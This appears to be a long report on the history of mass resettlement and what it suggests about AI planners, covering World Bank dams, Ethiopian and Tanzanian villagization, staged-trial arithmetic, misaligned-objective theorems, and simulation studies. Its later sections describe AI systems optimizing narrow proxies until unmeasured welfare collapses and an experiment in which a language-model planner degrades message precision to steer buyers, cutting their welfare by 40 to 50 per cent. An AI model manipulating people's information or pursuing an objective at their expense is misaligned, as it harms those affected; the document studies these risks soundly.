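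Of the 17 projects with a rating, 15 (88 per cent) had done well. The outcomes of another 27 were unknown, so the true share for all 44 could be anywhere from 34 per cent, if the unknown cases all went badly, to 95 per cent, if they all went well. The files also held less information as projects went on. Reviewers could not judge the expected effect on incomes in 9 of the projects' plans, or the actual effect in 24 projects. Borrowers' progress reports on resettlement were on file for only 10 projects. Reviewers nevertheless rated the Bank's supervision satisfactory or nearly so in 51 of the 59 projects.

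In March 2015 the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, acknowledged that the Bank had not done enough to supervise resettlement or track whether borrowers followed its policies. The Bank promised a new database, more support for specialist staff and closer supervision (World Bank, 2015). The statement came five days after journalists sent detailed questions, according to ICIJ (2015). ICIJ estimated that 3.4 million people lost their homes, land or livelihoods to Bank projects between 2004 and 2013.

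The Bank had known about the gaps for some time. Human Rights Watch (2015) reports that the Bank withheld the first part of its internal review for more than two years and the second for eight months. Both parts came out after the public consultation on the Bank's new rules had closed, so the people most likely to press for better monitoring could not use them.

### Sardar Sarovar: trying to halt a half-built dam

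At the Sardar Sarovar dam in India, a detailed warning came while most of the people in the reservoir's path were still in their homes. The World Bank had agreed in 1985 to lend money for the dam without proper resettlement plans. After years of protest, the Bank asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, and Thomas Berger, a Canadian human rights expert, to lead an independent review.

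The Morse Commission reported in June 1992 that resettling everyone properly was impossible under the conditions at the time. Neither the World Bank nor India had collected enough information about the people affected. Studies ran alongside construction, so their findings came too late to change the design. A memo and press release in the Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992) record Morse's advice that the Bank should "step back" and that construction should stop while the missing work was done. He told reporters that "an informed decision can't be made so long as construction continues".

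One reporter asked why 100,000 displaced people mattered so much when 40 million would benefit. Berger answered that international standards entitled displaced people to regain their standard of living, and that the review had to judge the project by those standards. He did not dispute that the dam might do more good than harm overall. The reporter's concern was also reasonable, because delay would have harmed people waiting for drinking water in drought-prone areas.

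The Bank chose to continue and set India targets for resettlement and the environment, to be met by 31 March 1993. Morse and Berger protested in a letter to the Bank's president that a staff document had misrepresented their findings to the board. They said it ignored their main conclusion about resettlement, that the Bank's strategy of seeking gradual improvements had failed (Independent Review, 1992). The state Government of Gujarat published a critique of the review, *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992).

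Two days before the deadline, India cancelled the remaining $181.5 million of the loan. By then the dam was about half complete. The Bank had agreed to finance only around 18 per cent of the project, so its withdrawal could not stop the work, and India eventually finished the dam.

Stopping had also become harder to justify economically. Suppose a dam costs 100 to build, brings benefits worth 90 and does 30 worth of harm to the people it displaces. It should not be built, because the cost and harm total 130, which is more than the benefits. But once builders have spent 50, the remaining cost and the harm total only 80, which is less than the benefits. A planner who correctly ignores the money already spent will then finish a dam that should have been rejected at the start.

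The World Bank's *Project Completion Report* (1995) estimated an annual return of 12 per cent on the whole project, but 17 per cent excluding what India had already spent, so construction had made the project look more worthwhile. Meanwhile, the estimate of people affected by the reservoir had risen from 67,340 to 131,245, partly because of population growth and better surveys.

The review did have some effect. By August 1993 India appeared to have met a substantial part of the Bank's targets, and the Bank acknowledged that it should have enforced its conditions earlier. The Bank's board created the Inspection Panel the same year. A credible threat to withdraw may therefore improve a programme that it can't stop, though the Bank had most of its leverage before construction began.

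Other programmes stopped or shrank for reasons that had little to do with evidence of harm. Indonesia cut transmigration in the mid-1980s because oil prices had collapsed. Ethiopia's first villagization campaign ended after Mengistu abandoned much of his socialist farm policy in March 1990, as he was losing a civil war and Soviet support. In Gambella, complaints of abuse helped persuade Britain to withdraw from the services programme in 2014, but villagization had already ended. The Oakland Institute's *Moral Bankruptcy* points out that the Bank then funded a successor that used the same system of grants. But the threat of harm can stop a programme before anyone moves if the people at risk have enough power, as the farmers who resisted the Mexican airport did.

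### Who could go back?

Once officials stopped enforcing villagization in 1990, many Ethiopians left the planned villages and rebuilt their houses on their old land. They had usually moved only a few kilometres, and many had never stopped farming the same fields. The northerners who had survived the resettlement of 1984–88 faced a journey of hundreds of kilometres. Many went home too, but other families were often farming their land by then. Distance also mattered in Ahmedabad, where the lottery winners' old neighbourhoods were still standing and within cycling distance of the new houses. About half of the winners who moved into those houses later left.

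In 2003 Ethiopia's government launched another resettlement programme, meant to move 2.2 million people within their own regions. This time it promised that settlers could return and would keep their rights to their old land for three years. Some did go back. The evidence on whether officials kept that land free for them is local and patchy, and comes largely from interviews, so it can't show how many people the promise protected.

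Three years may also be too short. Three years after moving to Sinpori in Tibet, many people still wanted to go back. A family may need several harvests to tell poor land from bad weather. A right that expires on a fixed date also gives officials a reason to discourage people from leaving before that date.

A promise without a deadline can also fail. In 1953 and 1955 the Canadian government moved 92 Inuit, most of them from Inukjuak in northern Quebec, to Grise Fiord and Resolute in the High Arctic. Some went about 2,000 kilometres north, to a place with months of winter darkness and different animals to hunt. Officials told the families they could return after two years if they were unhappy, but when people asked to leave, the government did not take them home.

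Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples held hearings on the relocation and in 1994 condemned the government for breaking this promise. Its account of the promise relies heavily on what the Inuit remembered, although government records also mention it. The government finally paid for people to return in the late 1980s, and about 40 did. By then many of their children had grown up and started families in the High Arctic, so the return separated families again. The government apologized in 2010.

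Several kinds of loss make it harder to go back, and they happen at different speeds:

- Officials can destroy a house in an afternoon.
- Land can pass to somebody else within a season. In Gambella the government had leased out or was offering investors 42 per cent of the region, including many places that people had been forced to leave. It denied any connection with villagization.
- Herds, tools and seed disappear when a family has to sell them to survive. Many Kazakh herders lost their animals this way.
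- Skills fade more slowly, and the next generation may never learn them. A child who grows up in a town may not know when to move cattle or which wild plants are safe to eat.
- Children form ties to the new place. After twenty years, returning may harm them in the same way that the original move harmed their parents.

A government could slow the first two losses simply by leaving houses standing and not giving the land to anyone else. Human Rights Watch recommended this for Gambella, asking officials not to transfer vacated land to investors for a period and to let people return at any time without intimidation. Nobody else can use the land while it is held empty, but allocating it risks having to evict a second family later. Safety matters as much as land. In its 2015 letter, the organization thought many of the Anuak refugees were unlikely to feel safe in Gambella even after the programme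 had ended.

### Why start with a few villages?

One lesson the World Bank drew from Sardar Sarovar was that lenders should finance smaller, self-contained parts of a very large project, or at least review the whole project thoroughly at the midpoint. The lesson applies well beyond dams, since a small first stage leaves fewer people to compensate or move back if a programme turns out badly.

Suppose a government is considering moving 100 villages and looks ten years ahead. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that moving would make each village better off by 1 unit a year, and a 40 per cent chance that it would make each one worse off by the same amount. It could move all 100 now, or it could take 20 villages, move 10 of them, chosen by lottery, and compare them with the other 10 for two years before deciding about the rest.

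If moving helps, the staged plan gains 10 × 10 = 100 units from the first 10 villages and 90 × 8 = 720 from the other 90, which move two years later. If moving harms people, it harms only people in the first 10.

| Plan | If moving helps | If moving harms | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all 100 villages now | +1,000 | −1,000 | +200 |
| Move 10, compare, then decide | +820 | −100 | +452 |
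| The same, but the 10 can go back after two years | +820 | −20 | +484 |
| Move 10, wait without a comparison, then move the rest | +820 | −820 | +164 |

The staged plan is worth 252 units more than moving everyone at once, so the surveys and extra administration would be justified if they used up no more than that. Allowing people to return adds another 32 units, a modest gain for the whole population, but it spares the first ten villages most of their loss.

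The last row shows why the government needs to compare the moved villages with villages that stay. If incomes are rising everywhere, officials who look only at the moved villages will conclude that the programme works even if it is harmful, and will move the other 90 either way. This is worse than having no trial, because if the programme is good, people have waited two years for a trial that didn't affect the decision.

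Moving everyone at once is sometimes better than staging. If *p* is the government's probability that moving helps, moving everyone now is worth 1,000 × (2*p* − 1) and the staged plan is worth 920*p* − 100. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.83, so if the trial itself cost nothing, a government should skip it only when more than 83 per cent sure of success. Few planners had grounds for such confidence, given how often living standards fell in Scudder's survey of dams. But when a volcano or a flood threatens a village, people could die during a two-year wait, so the threshold for moving everyone at once is lower.

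The example also assumes that two years are enough to reveal the harm. A two-year trial would have revealed the deaths in Ethiopia's resettlement camps within weeks, and probably hunger and lost harvests in other programmes, but it would have missed the lower adult earnings of the children moved in Santiago, which took decades to appear. The government would therefore have to keep tracking both groups after its decision and leave some villages unmoved for much longer.

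Finally, the first villages have to resemble the later ones. Officials who want a programme to go ahead may give a trial the best land and staff, as Tanzania's government did at Gallu. Even a careful study of Gallu would have shown little about how most Tanzanians would fare.

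## How could an AI planner repeat the pattern?

A comparison between moved and unmoved villages can reveal only the harm that officials measure. If they count clinic visits and incomes but the move damages something else, even a well-run trial will favour moving everyone. An AI planner would face the same difficulty. A small model shows how this can happen when the planner is competent, means well and uses no force.

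### A household with ten units to divide

Suppose a household can divide 10 units of time and resources between two goods. One good, *m*, is services such as schools and clinics, which the government measures. The other, *u*, is how well the household fits the place where it lives: whether it knows the soil, has relatives nearby and can walk to its fields quickly. Nobody measures that. The household's welfare is:

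W = √m + √u, where m + u = 10

The square roots make each extra unit of a good add less than the one before. A planner whose objective is the level of services will keep raising *m*, and the household loses a unit of *u* for each unit of *m* added.

| Services (*m*) | Fit with the place (*u*) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

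The household starts with few services, so adding more helps until *m* reaches 5. Beyond that, each additional unit does the household more harm than good. At 8, it has four times the services it started with but is no better off than at the start. At 10, it is about a quarter worse off than at the start, although the planner's own figure has risen at every step.

A pilot that raised services from 2 to 4 would deliver about nine tenths of the possible gain, and an honest survey of the household would confirm the improvement. But this result would not be evidence for raising services to 10.

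Early results look even better when the harm is delayed. A clinic can open in a month, while debts, loneliness and poor harvests build up over years. Suppose the government raises services to 10 at once, and only a quarter of the loss of fit has appeared when the surveyors arrive. They will find *u* at 6 and welfare at √10 + √6 = 5.61, which is higher than the household can ever sustain. Welfare will then fall to 3.16 as the rest of the loss appears.

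Households also differ. If another household cares twice as much about fit, its welfare is √m + 2√u, and it is best off at *m* = 2. Moving it from there to *m* = 5 lowers its welfare by 0.36, while the same move raises the original household's welfare by 0.23. If three in four households are like the original one, moving them all raises average welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that using a plain average is already a decision about distribution, since it gives everyone's benefit the same weight. They add that people know things about themselves that a planner does not, and may refuse to take part. The household that cares more about fit would stay at *m* = 2 if it had the choice.

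Improving services does not always reduce fit. On-site upgrading in Santiago gave families better houses without moving them away. In Chile upgrading also cost about a third less than relocation, so a planner that ignored fit but counted costs correctly would still have chosen it. Where relocation is the cheaper way to deliver services, such a planner would have no reason to avoid it.

### When must a fixed objective end in harm?

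Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They imagine a world with several attributes that people value, and an AI system whose objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- people always prefer more of every attribute;
- resources are limited, so that eventually more of one attribute means less of another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
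- the objective never changes, and the system goes on until it has raised the objective as far as it can.

If the process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still trade a little of a missing attribute for more of something in the objective, so the process would not have converged.

Reaching the floor is not always a disaster, as the household in the example loses only a quarter of its welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, for any given level of welfare, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set.) Second, the floor of a missing attribute must be low enough. Optimization will then eventually bring welfare down to or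 below any level one names.

The importance of the floor fits the history of resettlement. Evicted people in Addis Ababa lost neighbours but could still telephone friends and make new ones. The floor was much lower for Kazakh herders, who lost their food and could starve to death.

The theorem applies less to a planner that stops early or changes its target. It no longer guarantees harm if somebody can correct the objective or switch the system off in time. Governments do revise their targets, and ministries tend to run out of money long before they maximize anything. Ethiopia's government, for example, could not pay for the clinics it had promised.

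Later work concentrates on how capable the system is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score only outcomes, whatever the system did to reach them. They ask how much information about people's real preferences such an objective would need before a highly capable system could pursue it safely. Their answer is a lower bound:

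information needed ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D(v, q)

Here *a* is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. The safety threshold is *v*, and *q* is roughly how well people would fare if the system pursued an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If *a* is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

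Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for an AI system that maintains a company's software could run to millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate depends on values of *a* and *q* that nobody has measured for any real policy. Their main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. In resettlement, though, a failed harvest in one village is evidence about the next village on the same soil. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but leave more realistic kinds of learning for future work.

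They also prove that even an objective that carries very little information can leave people better off than before, provided the system optimizes it only weakly. The household example follows the same pattern, with a gain up to *m* = 5 and a loss beyond *m* = 8.

In their model, skilled behaviour causes harm, and random or simple behaviour is safe. But much of the harm in resettlement came from incompetence. Ethiopia's ruler picked a deadly site from a helicopter, and officials in Kazakhstan sent herders to places without enough water. A competent AI planner might well avoid such blunders. The history therefore supports the theory best where officials were competent, as in Santiago, where the government delivered the houses it had promised but the children who moved went on to earn less.

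### Whose goals would the system pursue?

An AI planner could also harm the population while doing exactly what its operator wanted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it takes into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system increases engagement on a social network but also increases political polarization, and its owner finds out and changes nothing. Similarly, a directly aligned planner working for Ethiopia's government in 1984 would have filled the resettlement quotas faster.

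In their account, direct alignment can itself fail because the operator misjudges its own goals, conveys them badly to the system, or conveys them well but gets the wrong actions. Training can cause either of the last two failures, because a developer rewards a model through a grader whose standards may differ from what the developer or the public wants. A model trained this way is in a similar position to the township head in Tibet who had to collect signatures regardless of what the herders wanted.

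A planner can also affect what people know about its plans. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner that sends each person a message about a choice, such as whether to buy a new car, and decides how reliable that message is. The planner cannot lie, and everyone knows how reliable the messages are. People also see what earlier buyers chose.

Suppose people think there is a 70 per cent chance that the car is good, and each buyer gets a private message that is right 75 per cent of the time. If a buyer's message is negative, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the car is good to 44 per cent, and the buyer doesn't buy it. If the planner makes the messages vaguer, so that they are right only 65 per cent of the time, a negative message lowers the chance only to 56 per cent, and the buyer still buys the car. The next person learns nothing from the purchase, because the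 buyer would have bought the car whatever the message was. If the car is bad, everyone after that can make the same mistake.

In simulations, Arghal and colleagues used language models as both the planner and the buyers. When the car was bad and the planner's goal was to sell it, the planner reduced the buyers' welfare by 40 to 50 per cent. For most states of public opinion, the language model's choices were within 10 per cent of the mathematically best strategy.

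The experiment involved no human buyers, and the researchers gave the planner its goal, so it is evidence that such a system can do this but not that it would do so unprompted. Still, the method would suit a government that wanted people to move. Officials in Tibet's Nyima county had to threaten herders to stop them from sharing bad news about a resettlement site. A system that ran the official information service could get a similar result by making its reports less precise.

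### What have AI planners done in experiments?

No experiment has put an AI planner in charge of a real population. Researchers have tested planners on simulated populations, with encouraging results on the measures the planners were optimizing.

An early example is Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. They used a system called the AI Economist to redo American policy in the COVID-19 pandemic. One simulated actor for each state and one for Washington, D.C., decided how strict restrictions should be. A federal planner decided how much to pay people, up to $55 a day each. All of them learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting towards those that score well. Each actor's score was a weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index:

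score = α × health + (1 − α) × economy

Over the thirteen months from March 2020, the federal score was 4.7 per cent higher under the AI policies than under the policies governments used, and 33 of the 51 state-level actors did better. The AI policies led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment, and subsidies totalled $35 billion instead of the actual $630 billion.

These results depend heavily on α. When the researchers quadrupled the weight the federal planner gave to health relative to the economy, its subsidies rose about 125-fold, to $4.4 trillion. Governments rarely agree on such a number, and if a small committee set it, that committee would in effect decide the policy.

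The simulation also treated everyone in a state alike, so it could show that a state had lost, but not that its waiters had lost while its accountants gained. Ethiopia's national statistics hid Gambella in the same way. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the simulation, and they do not endorse using the policies in practice. Their policies also had the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers had fitted the simulation to data from the whole of 2020.

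Newer planners use language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model set income taxes for 100 simulated workers, whose skills matched US census data. Its taxes produced 93 per cent more welfare than the actual US tax schedule, while a simple search through alternative tax rates produced 114 per cent more. Both figures partly reflect how the researchers defined welfare. A language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction carried a large penalty.

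The planner did much worse when it changed taxes often. It reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare with 8 rounds between changes, and 90 per cent with 128. Workers needed about 120 rounds to adjust their hours, so a planner that changed taxes sooner was learning from people who were still adjusting. Families who resettle may need several harvests to adjust, and their children's earnings take decades to appear.

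Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) work on this problem of delay in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*. They place a language model inside six simulated economies, where a policy's effects may appear several quarters after the decision. Their training method estimates future results so that it can give an early decision some of the credit or blame for them. That could help with delays of a few years, but not with effects that the simulation leaves out.

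Karten and colleagues also let workers vote on who should be the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Outvoted residents of Newfoundland's outports faced a similar problem.

#### Do language models care about who gets what?

How an AI planner could repeat the pattern seems to depend on the role researchers give it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, each of which divided simulated paid work among 12 recipients of differing ability. Giving every task to the best workers raised output per unit of cost but was less equal than sharing the tasks out. The table compares three of the models with simple rules. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, so 1 means everyone got the same number of tasks.

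| Who allocated the tasks | Equality | Output per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal model (Kimi-K2) | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| Most productive model (Hunyuan-TurboS) | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| Lowest overall score (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Rule favouring the most productive | 0.250 | 122.2 |
| Rule favouring whoever had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour output and create severe inequality as a result. But every model also produced far less than the simple productivity rule. On the researchers' combined score, which multiplies equality by output, random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. The models gave up a good deal of equality for little gain in output. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may allocate better. The recipients were also small language models, so the study did not capture the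 hardship people can suffer when the work goes to someone else.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite when models judged their own share. Each model played one of four pirates dividing treasure and decided whether its portion was acceptable. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than 150 people who had answered the same questions. They especially favored divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. But they essentially never accepted a swap that helped another pirate and worsened their own share, though people sometimes did. Changing the wording of the question changed the standard the models applied.

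Larger models did not agree with people more often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest one tested, agreed with the human answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4. A government therefore could not predict how a model would share out land or houses from its performance on other tasks, or even from its answers about fairness in a different role.

#### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

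A planner might test its plan on a simulated population to look for harm before moving anyone. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers, who work for a technology company, simulated Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 language-model agents that earned wages, ran businesses and set prices.

When the researchers gave 20 agents a cash grant, the agents spent only 3 to 4 per cent of it. Real households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. A planner that tested compensation payments in this town would conclude that displaced families save nearly all of the money. When more tourists came, business revenue rose more than fourfold, but wages hardly changed. Replacing the language model behind the agents changed every outcome the researchers measured, so a planner might get a different forecast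 by switching supplier.

The length of the test mattered too. After two simulated weeks, the ranking of agents from rich to poor had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 with the starting ranking. The correlation fell to 0.83 by 12 weeks and 0.75 by 26 weeks, though these later figures come from only five runs, one of which lasted the full 26 weeks. Most studies of this kind stop after two weeks, and a researcher who did so here would have concluded that the town's distribution of wealth was fixed.

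### Which of Scott's conditions would an AI planner supply?

Scott thought disaster required four conditions together: administrative simplification, high-modernist confidence, a coercive state and a civil society too weak to resist. An AI planner would supply some of these more readily than others.

| Condition | What an AI planner could supply | What a government would have to add |
|---|---|---|
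| Simplification | registers, maps and rankings built from images, phone records and text | access to the data and authority to act on it |
| High-modernist confidence | precise plans with a predicted gain | officials who trust the plan over people's objections |
| Coercion | automatic refusal of payments or services | laws, police and soldiers |
| Weak civil society | control over what people read about a programme | arrests, bans and pressure on the press |

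Such systems are best at simplification. Togo's government used them to get cash to poor people, but another government could use the same kind of register to identify households that have not yet moved.

A system that optimizes a fixed objective acts as if that objective were complete, which is close to what Scott objected to in high modernism. Because software has no ideology, confidence in the plan would mostly have to come from officials. A forecast of 93 per cent more welfare could easily make them confident, particularly if they did not ask how the researchers had defined welfare.

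A good deal of the coercion in resettlement didn't involve burning down houses, which an AI planner can't do by itself. Ethiopian officials filled quotas by withholding food aid, and officials in Tibet moved children's schools before their parents had agreed to go. Where a computer's ranking already determines who gets payments, as it did in Togo, a government could change the rules to make payments conditional on moving. It would need far fewer people to carry out the threat.

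Weakening civil society still requires a government, though information control could make it easier. Tanzania needed years and an entire school system to teach the political lessons that left people less inclined to question authority.

By this reasoning, an AI planner working under courts, elections and a free press is unlikely to cause anything like the Kazakh famine, but it could still cause the smaller losses. Newfoundland's government was elected, and so was India's when it built the Sardar Sarovar dam, yet both moved people who ended up worse off. Scott's conditions explain how plans become catastrophes better than they explain ordinary impoverishment, which requires little more than a narrow objective and people without the votes or money to change it.

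### Would removing local officials help?

Every programme in the historical record depended on large numbers of people to carry it out, and they used their own discretion in doing so. An AI planner might replace many of them, so it matters a great deal whether their discretion protected the people being resettled.

Sometimes it did protect people. In Tanzania, the elders of Mahambe got their first order to move reversed, and officials largely spared the regions where many of their own relatives farmed. But this protection favoured people with connections.

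In the deadliest campaigns, local discretion often made things worse. Some Ethiopian officials used the quotas to settle quarrels, and district officials in Kazakhstan shifted the burden from farmers to herders. An AI planner that applied one rule to everyone would have no grudges and could not take bribes. It might also have made sure that newly settled herders received the aid meant for them.

Incentives seem to explain most of the difference. Officials could be lenient when missing a target had few consequences for them, but when they might lose their jobs over it, they shifted the harm onto the weakest people. Replacing officials with software would remove both the favouritism and the leniency. That could be an improvement if the target were harmless, but with a target like Kazakhstan's meat quota, consistent enforcement would have been worse for anyone an official had quietly let off.

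It is hard to know how often that happened, because abuses produce complaints, investigations and refugees' testimony, while an official who fails to carry out an order has good reason to leave no record. The surviving evidence therefore probably makes local officials look more harmful than they were.

Uneven enforcement also had an unintended benefit. Tanzanian districts villagized to different degrees, so Osafo-Kwaako could compare them decades later and find that people in the most affected districts were poorer. A single system that moved everyone at the same speed and in the same way would have left no such differences to study.

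## Would a planner with far more information avoid the damage?

Planners' ignorance caused much of the harm in mass resettlement. Ethiopian officials chose sites without surveying the soil, and Indonesian officials sent rice farmers to land unlike any they had worked. A simulation suggests that matching the Indonesian farmers to land better would have raised rice output by 27 per cent. An AI planner could combine soil maps, satellite images, phone records and thousands of interviews.

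More information would prevent the damage only if someone can record the knowledge that matters, the planner's objective gives it some weight, and the people who have it gain something by reporting it truthfully. People often conflate these conditions, and a programme can fail on any one of them. In Kazakhstan a commission had recorded the abuses by 1928, but the leadership wanted grain and meat more than it wanted to stop the abuses. In Tibet officials recorded an answer from every household, but herders had strong reasons to sign regardless of what they thought.

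### Can a planner record what people know?

The best-known argument that planners can't know enough comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in 1945 that no one person has all the facts this would require. For example, one person knows which lorries travel half empty, and another knows where to find spare stock. Such facts also change quickly, so a report may be out of date by the time it reaches the board. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions.

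Acemoglu (2023) asks whether AI has changed this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it has, in two ways. AI can turn unwritten know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, for example by learning from records of skilled people at work. It also lets a headquarters consider far more information at once. Walmart had moved in this direction by the early 1990s, when its head office had sales data from every store and decided what each one would stock.

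Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, each with an asset such as a shop. Once the headquarters has the managers' information, central control is sure to produce more in total if:

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

λ is how many times more an extra unit of a manager's effort produces when headquarters coordinates the shops. K is the number of shops headquarters can track, and α is the share of that extra output a manager could achieve alone. With 10 shops and α at 0.5, a headquarters that can track only 5 shops (K = 5) needs λ above 3.2. If AI lets it track all 10 (K = 10), λ only has to exceed 1.6.

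The model is less reassuring about resettlement than about shops because it assumes that everyone agrees on who will be in charge and then shares the proceeds. Villagers facing a resettlement agency have seldom agreed to its control or shared in the proceeds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralization can weaken people's incentive to acquire skills. For example, a farmer who no longer decides what to plant has less reason to work out why a crop failed.

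Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could just as well help the people on the spot. A restaurant owner could use it to forecast demand as well as a large chain does. By the same logic, a settler in Indonesia could have asked a model why rice was turning sickly on acidic soil, and a villager could get similar advice without moving.

Scott's objection is harder to answer with more data. He held that local knowledge exists in what people do, so it disappears when they stop doing it. Suppose a planner had perfectly recorded what Tanzanian farmers knew in 1970 and then moved them. The record would describe fields that many of them no longer worked and contain little about the new ones. A similar record of the Kazakh steppe would have gone out of date even sooner, because good soil in one year might be poor the next. Satellites can now track the grass, but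 they can't detect an understanding between two families about who may graze there. A column in Addis Fortune (2026) interprets Hayek similarly, as concerned with how people create information as well as how they use it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods and that machines still do badly with rare cases and unusual preferences. They expect these limits to shrink as AI improves. But mass resettlement creates its own turbulence, because it puts thousands of people into a situation that no earlier data describe.

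### Can language models record what statistics leave out?

Much of what Tanzanian villagers told Askew, about graves, grazing and neighbours, would never have appeared in an official table. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could help record such things. It contrasts thin description, such as a count or a price, with what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called thick description, which explains what an act means to the people involved.

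Their example is the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. In a trade ledger, this would look pointless. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found that the objects symbolized achievement and social standing.

Until recently only people could write or interpret such accounts, so governments could not use many of them. Kommers and colleagues propose automating qualitative coding, in which a researcher defines a theme in words and scores each text for it, perhaps from 0 to 3. A language model would write the definitions and apply them, and human coders would check a sample. Askew had 26 interviews, but a model could read 26,000 and count how many mentioned the walk to the fields.

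That would be better than counting houses, but a planner can optimize these numerical scores like any other proxy. It might lower a "distress" score by teaching people to complain less. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that their method could end up with a narrow measure "insidiously masquerading as the deeper thing", and that a government could use it to look for dissent.

Summaries can also lose the comments that matter most. Daniel Berliner found that language models group public comments into common themes well but are weak at spotting rare and unexpected ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Suppose 9,990 villagers complain about distance and ten warn that the new site floods every twenty years. A summary of the main concerns could easily omit the flood warning. A government could also ask the model to list unusual claims, but someone would then have to check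 which were true.

The essay still predicts that language models will ease part of Hayek's problem by connecting records held in different offices. This could have helped Indonesia's transmigration agencies, which were poorly coordinated.

### Matching refugees to places in Switzerland

The strongest evidence that an algorithm can choose better places for people to live comes from a randomized trial in Switzerland, which assigns refugees to its 26 cantons, usually without asking where they want to go. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoMatch, a system some of the researchers had designed. It predicts how much each refugee would work in each canton, then recommends placements that raise total predicted employment.

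Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly divided about 2,000 cases, each a person or a family, into two groups. One group received GeoMatch's recommendations, and the other received recommendations drawn at random under the same rules, which is close to normal practice. Each group had its own identical set of places, so GeoMatch could change who went where but could not send more people to cantons with more jobs. Placement officers did not know which method had produced a recommendation, and they followed about 97 per cent of them.

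| Outcome | Random recommendation | Effect of GeoMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first three years spent in work | 22.3% | +2.2 points |
| The same, for people placed in 2022–23 | 22.3% | +3.9 points |
| At least one adult in work after three years | 47.7% | +5.2 points |
| At least one adult kept a job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 points |

The first result, which the researchers had named in advance as their main test, is about 0.8 months of extra work per adult, with a margin of error from almost nothing to twice that. But the system was very cheap to run. Bansak and colleagues estimate that each franc spent running it brought the government about 27 francs in lower benefits and higher contributions and taxes, excluding development costs. GeoMatch achieved this without data on education or work experience, which the Swiss register does not record.

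The researchers detected no benefit for people placed in 2020 and 2021. They had trained the model on data from the labour market before the pandemic, and in those years its rankings hardly distinguished between the cantons it most often recommended. They retrained it about every three months, but had to wait three years to see whether a placement had worked. Hayek's point about changing circumstances applies here, and it would apply even more to a planner waiting to see how resettled children fared as adults. The pandemic is a plausible explanation for the lack of benefit, but it is unproven because the researchers had not planned the comparison between years.

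The trial is also a reason to discount gains that researchers calculate from old data. An earlier study had predicted that matching would raise employment by 11 percentage points. The most comparable figure from the trial is 4.6 points. The real system had to place people as they arrived and keep nationalities balanced across cantons, while the earlier calculation could rearrange a whole year's arrivals at once. When the researchers accounted for the real constraints, they predicted a gain of 3.0 points for 2022–23, slightly below the actual gain of 3.9.

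The trial's success supports only a narrow conclusion about resettlement. The government was going to send these refugees somewhere, so the trial compared two ways of assigning them, and nobody lost an established home. It measured work, which people can gain while losing social ties, as the evictees in Addis Ababa did. Only about 5 per cent of cases in the comparison group had a member leave the assigned canton within three years, but Swiss law restricts such moves, so this doesn't show that people were content. Still, the case for using such a system is strong where officials have to place people anyway and would otherwise choose almost blindly.

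### How do language models do on planners' questions?

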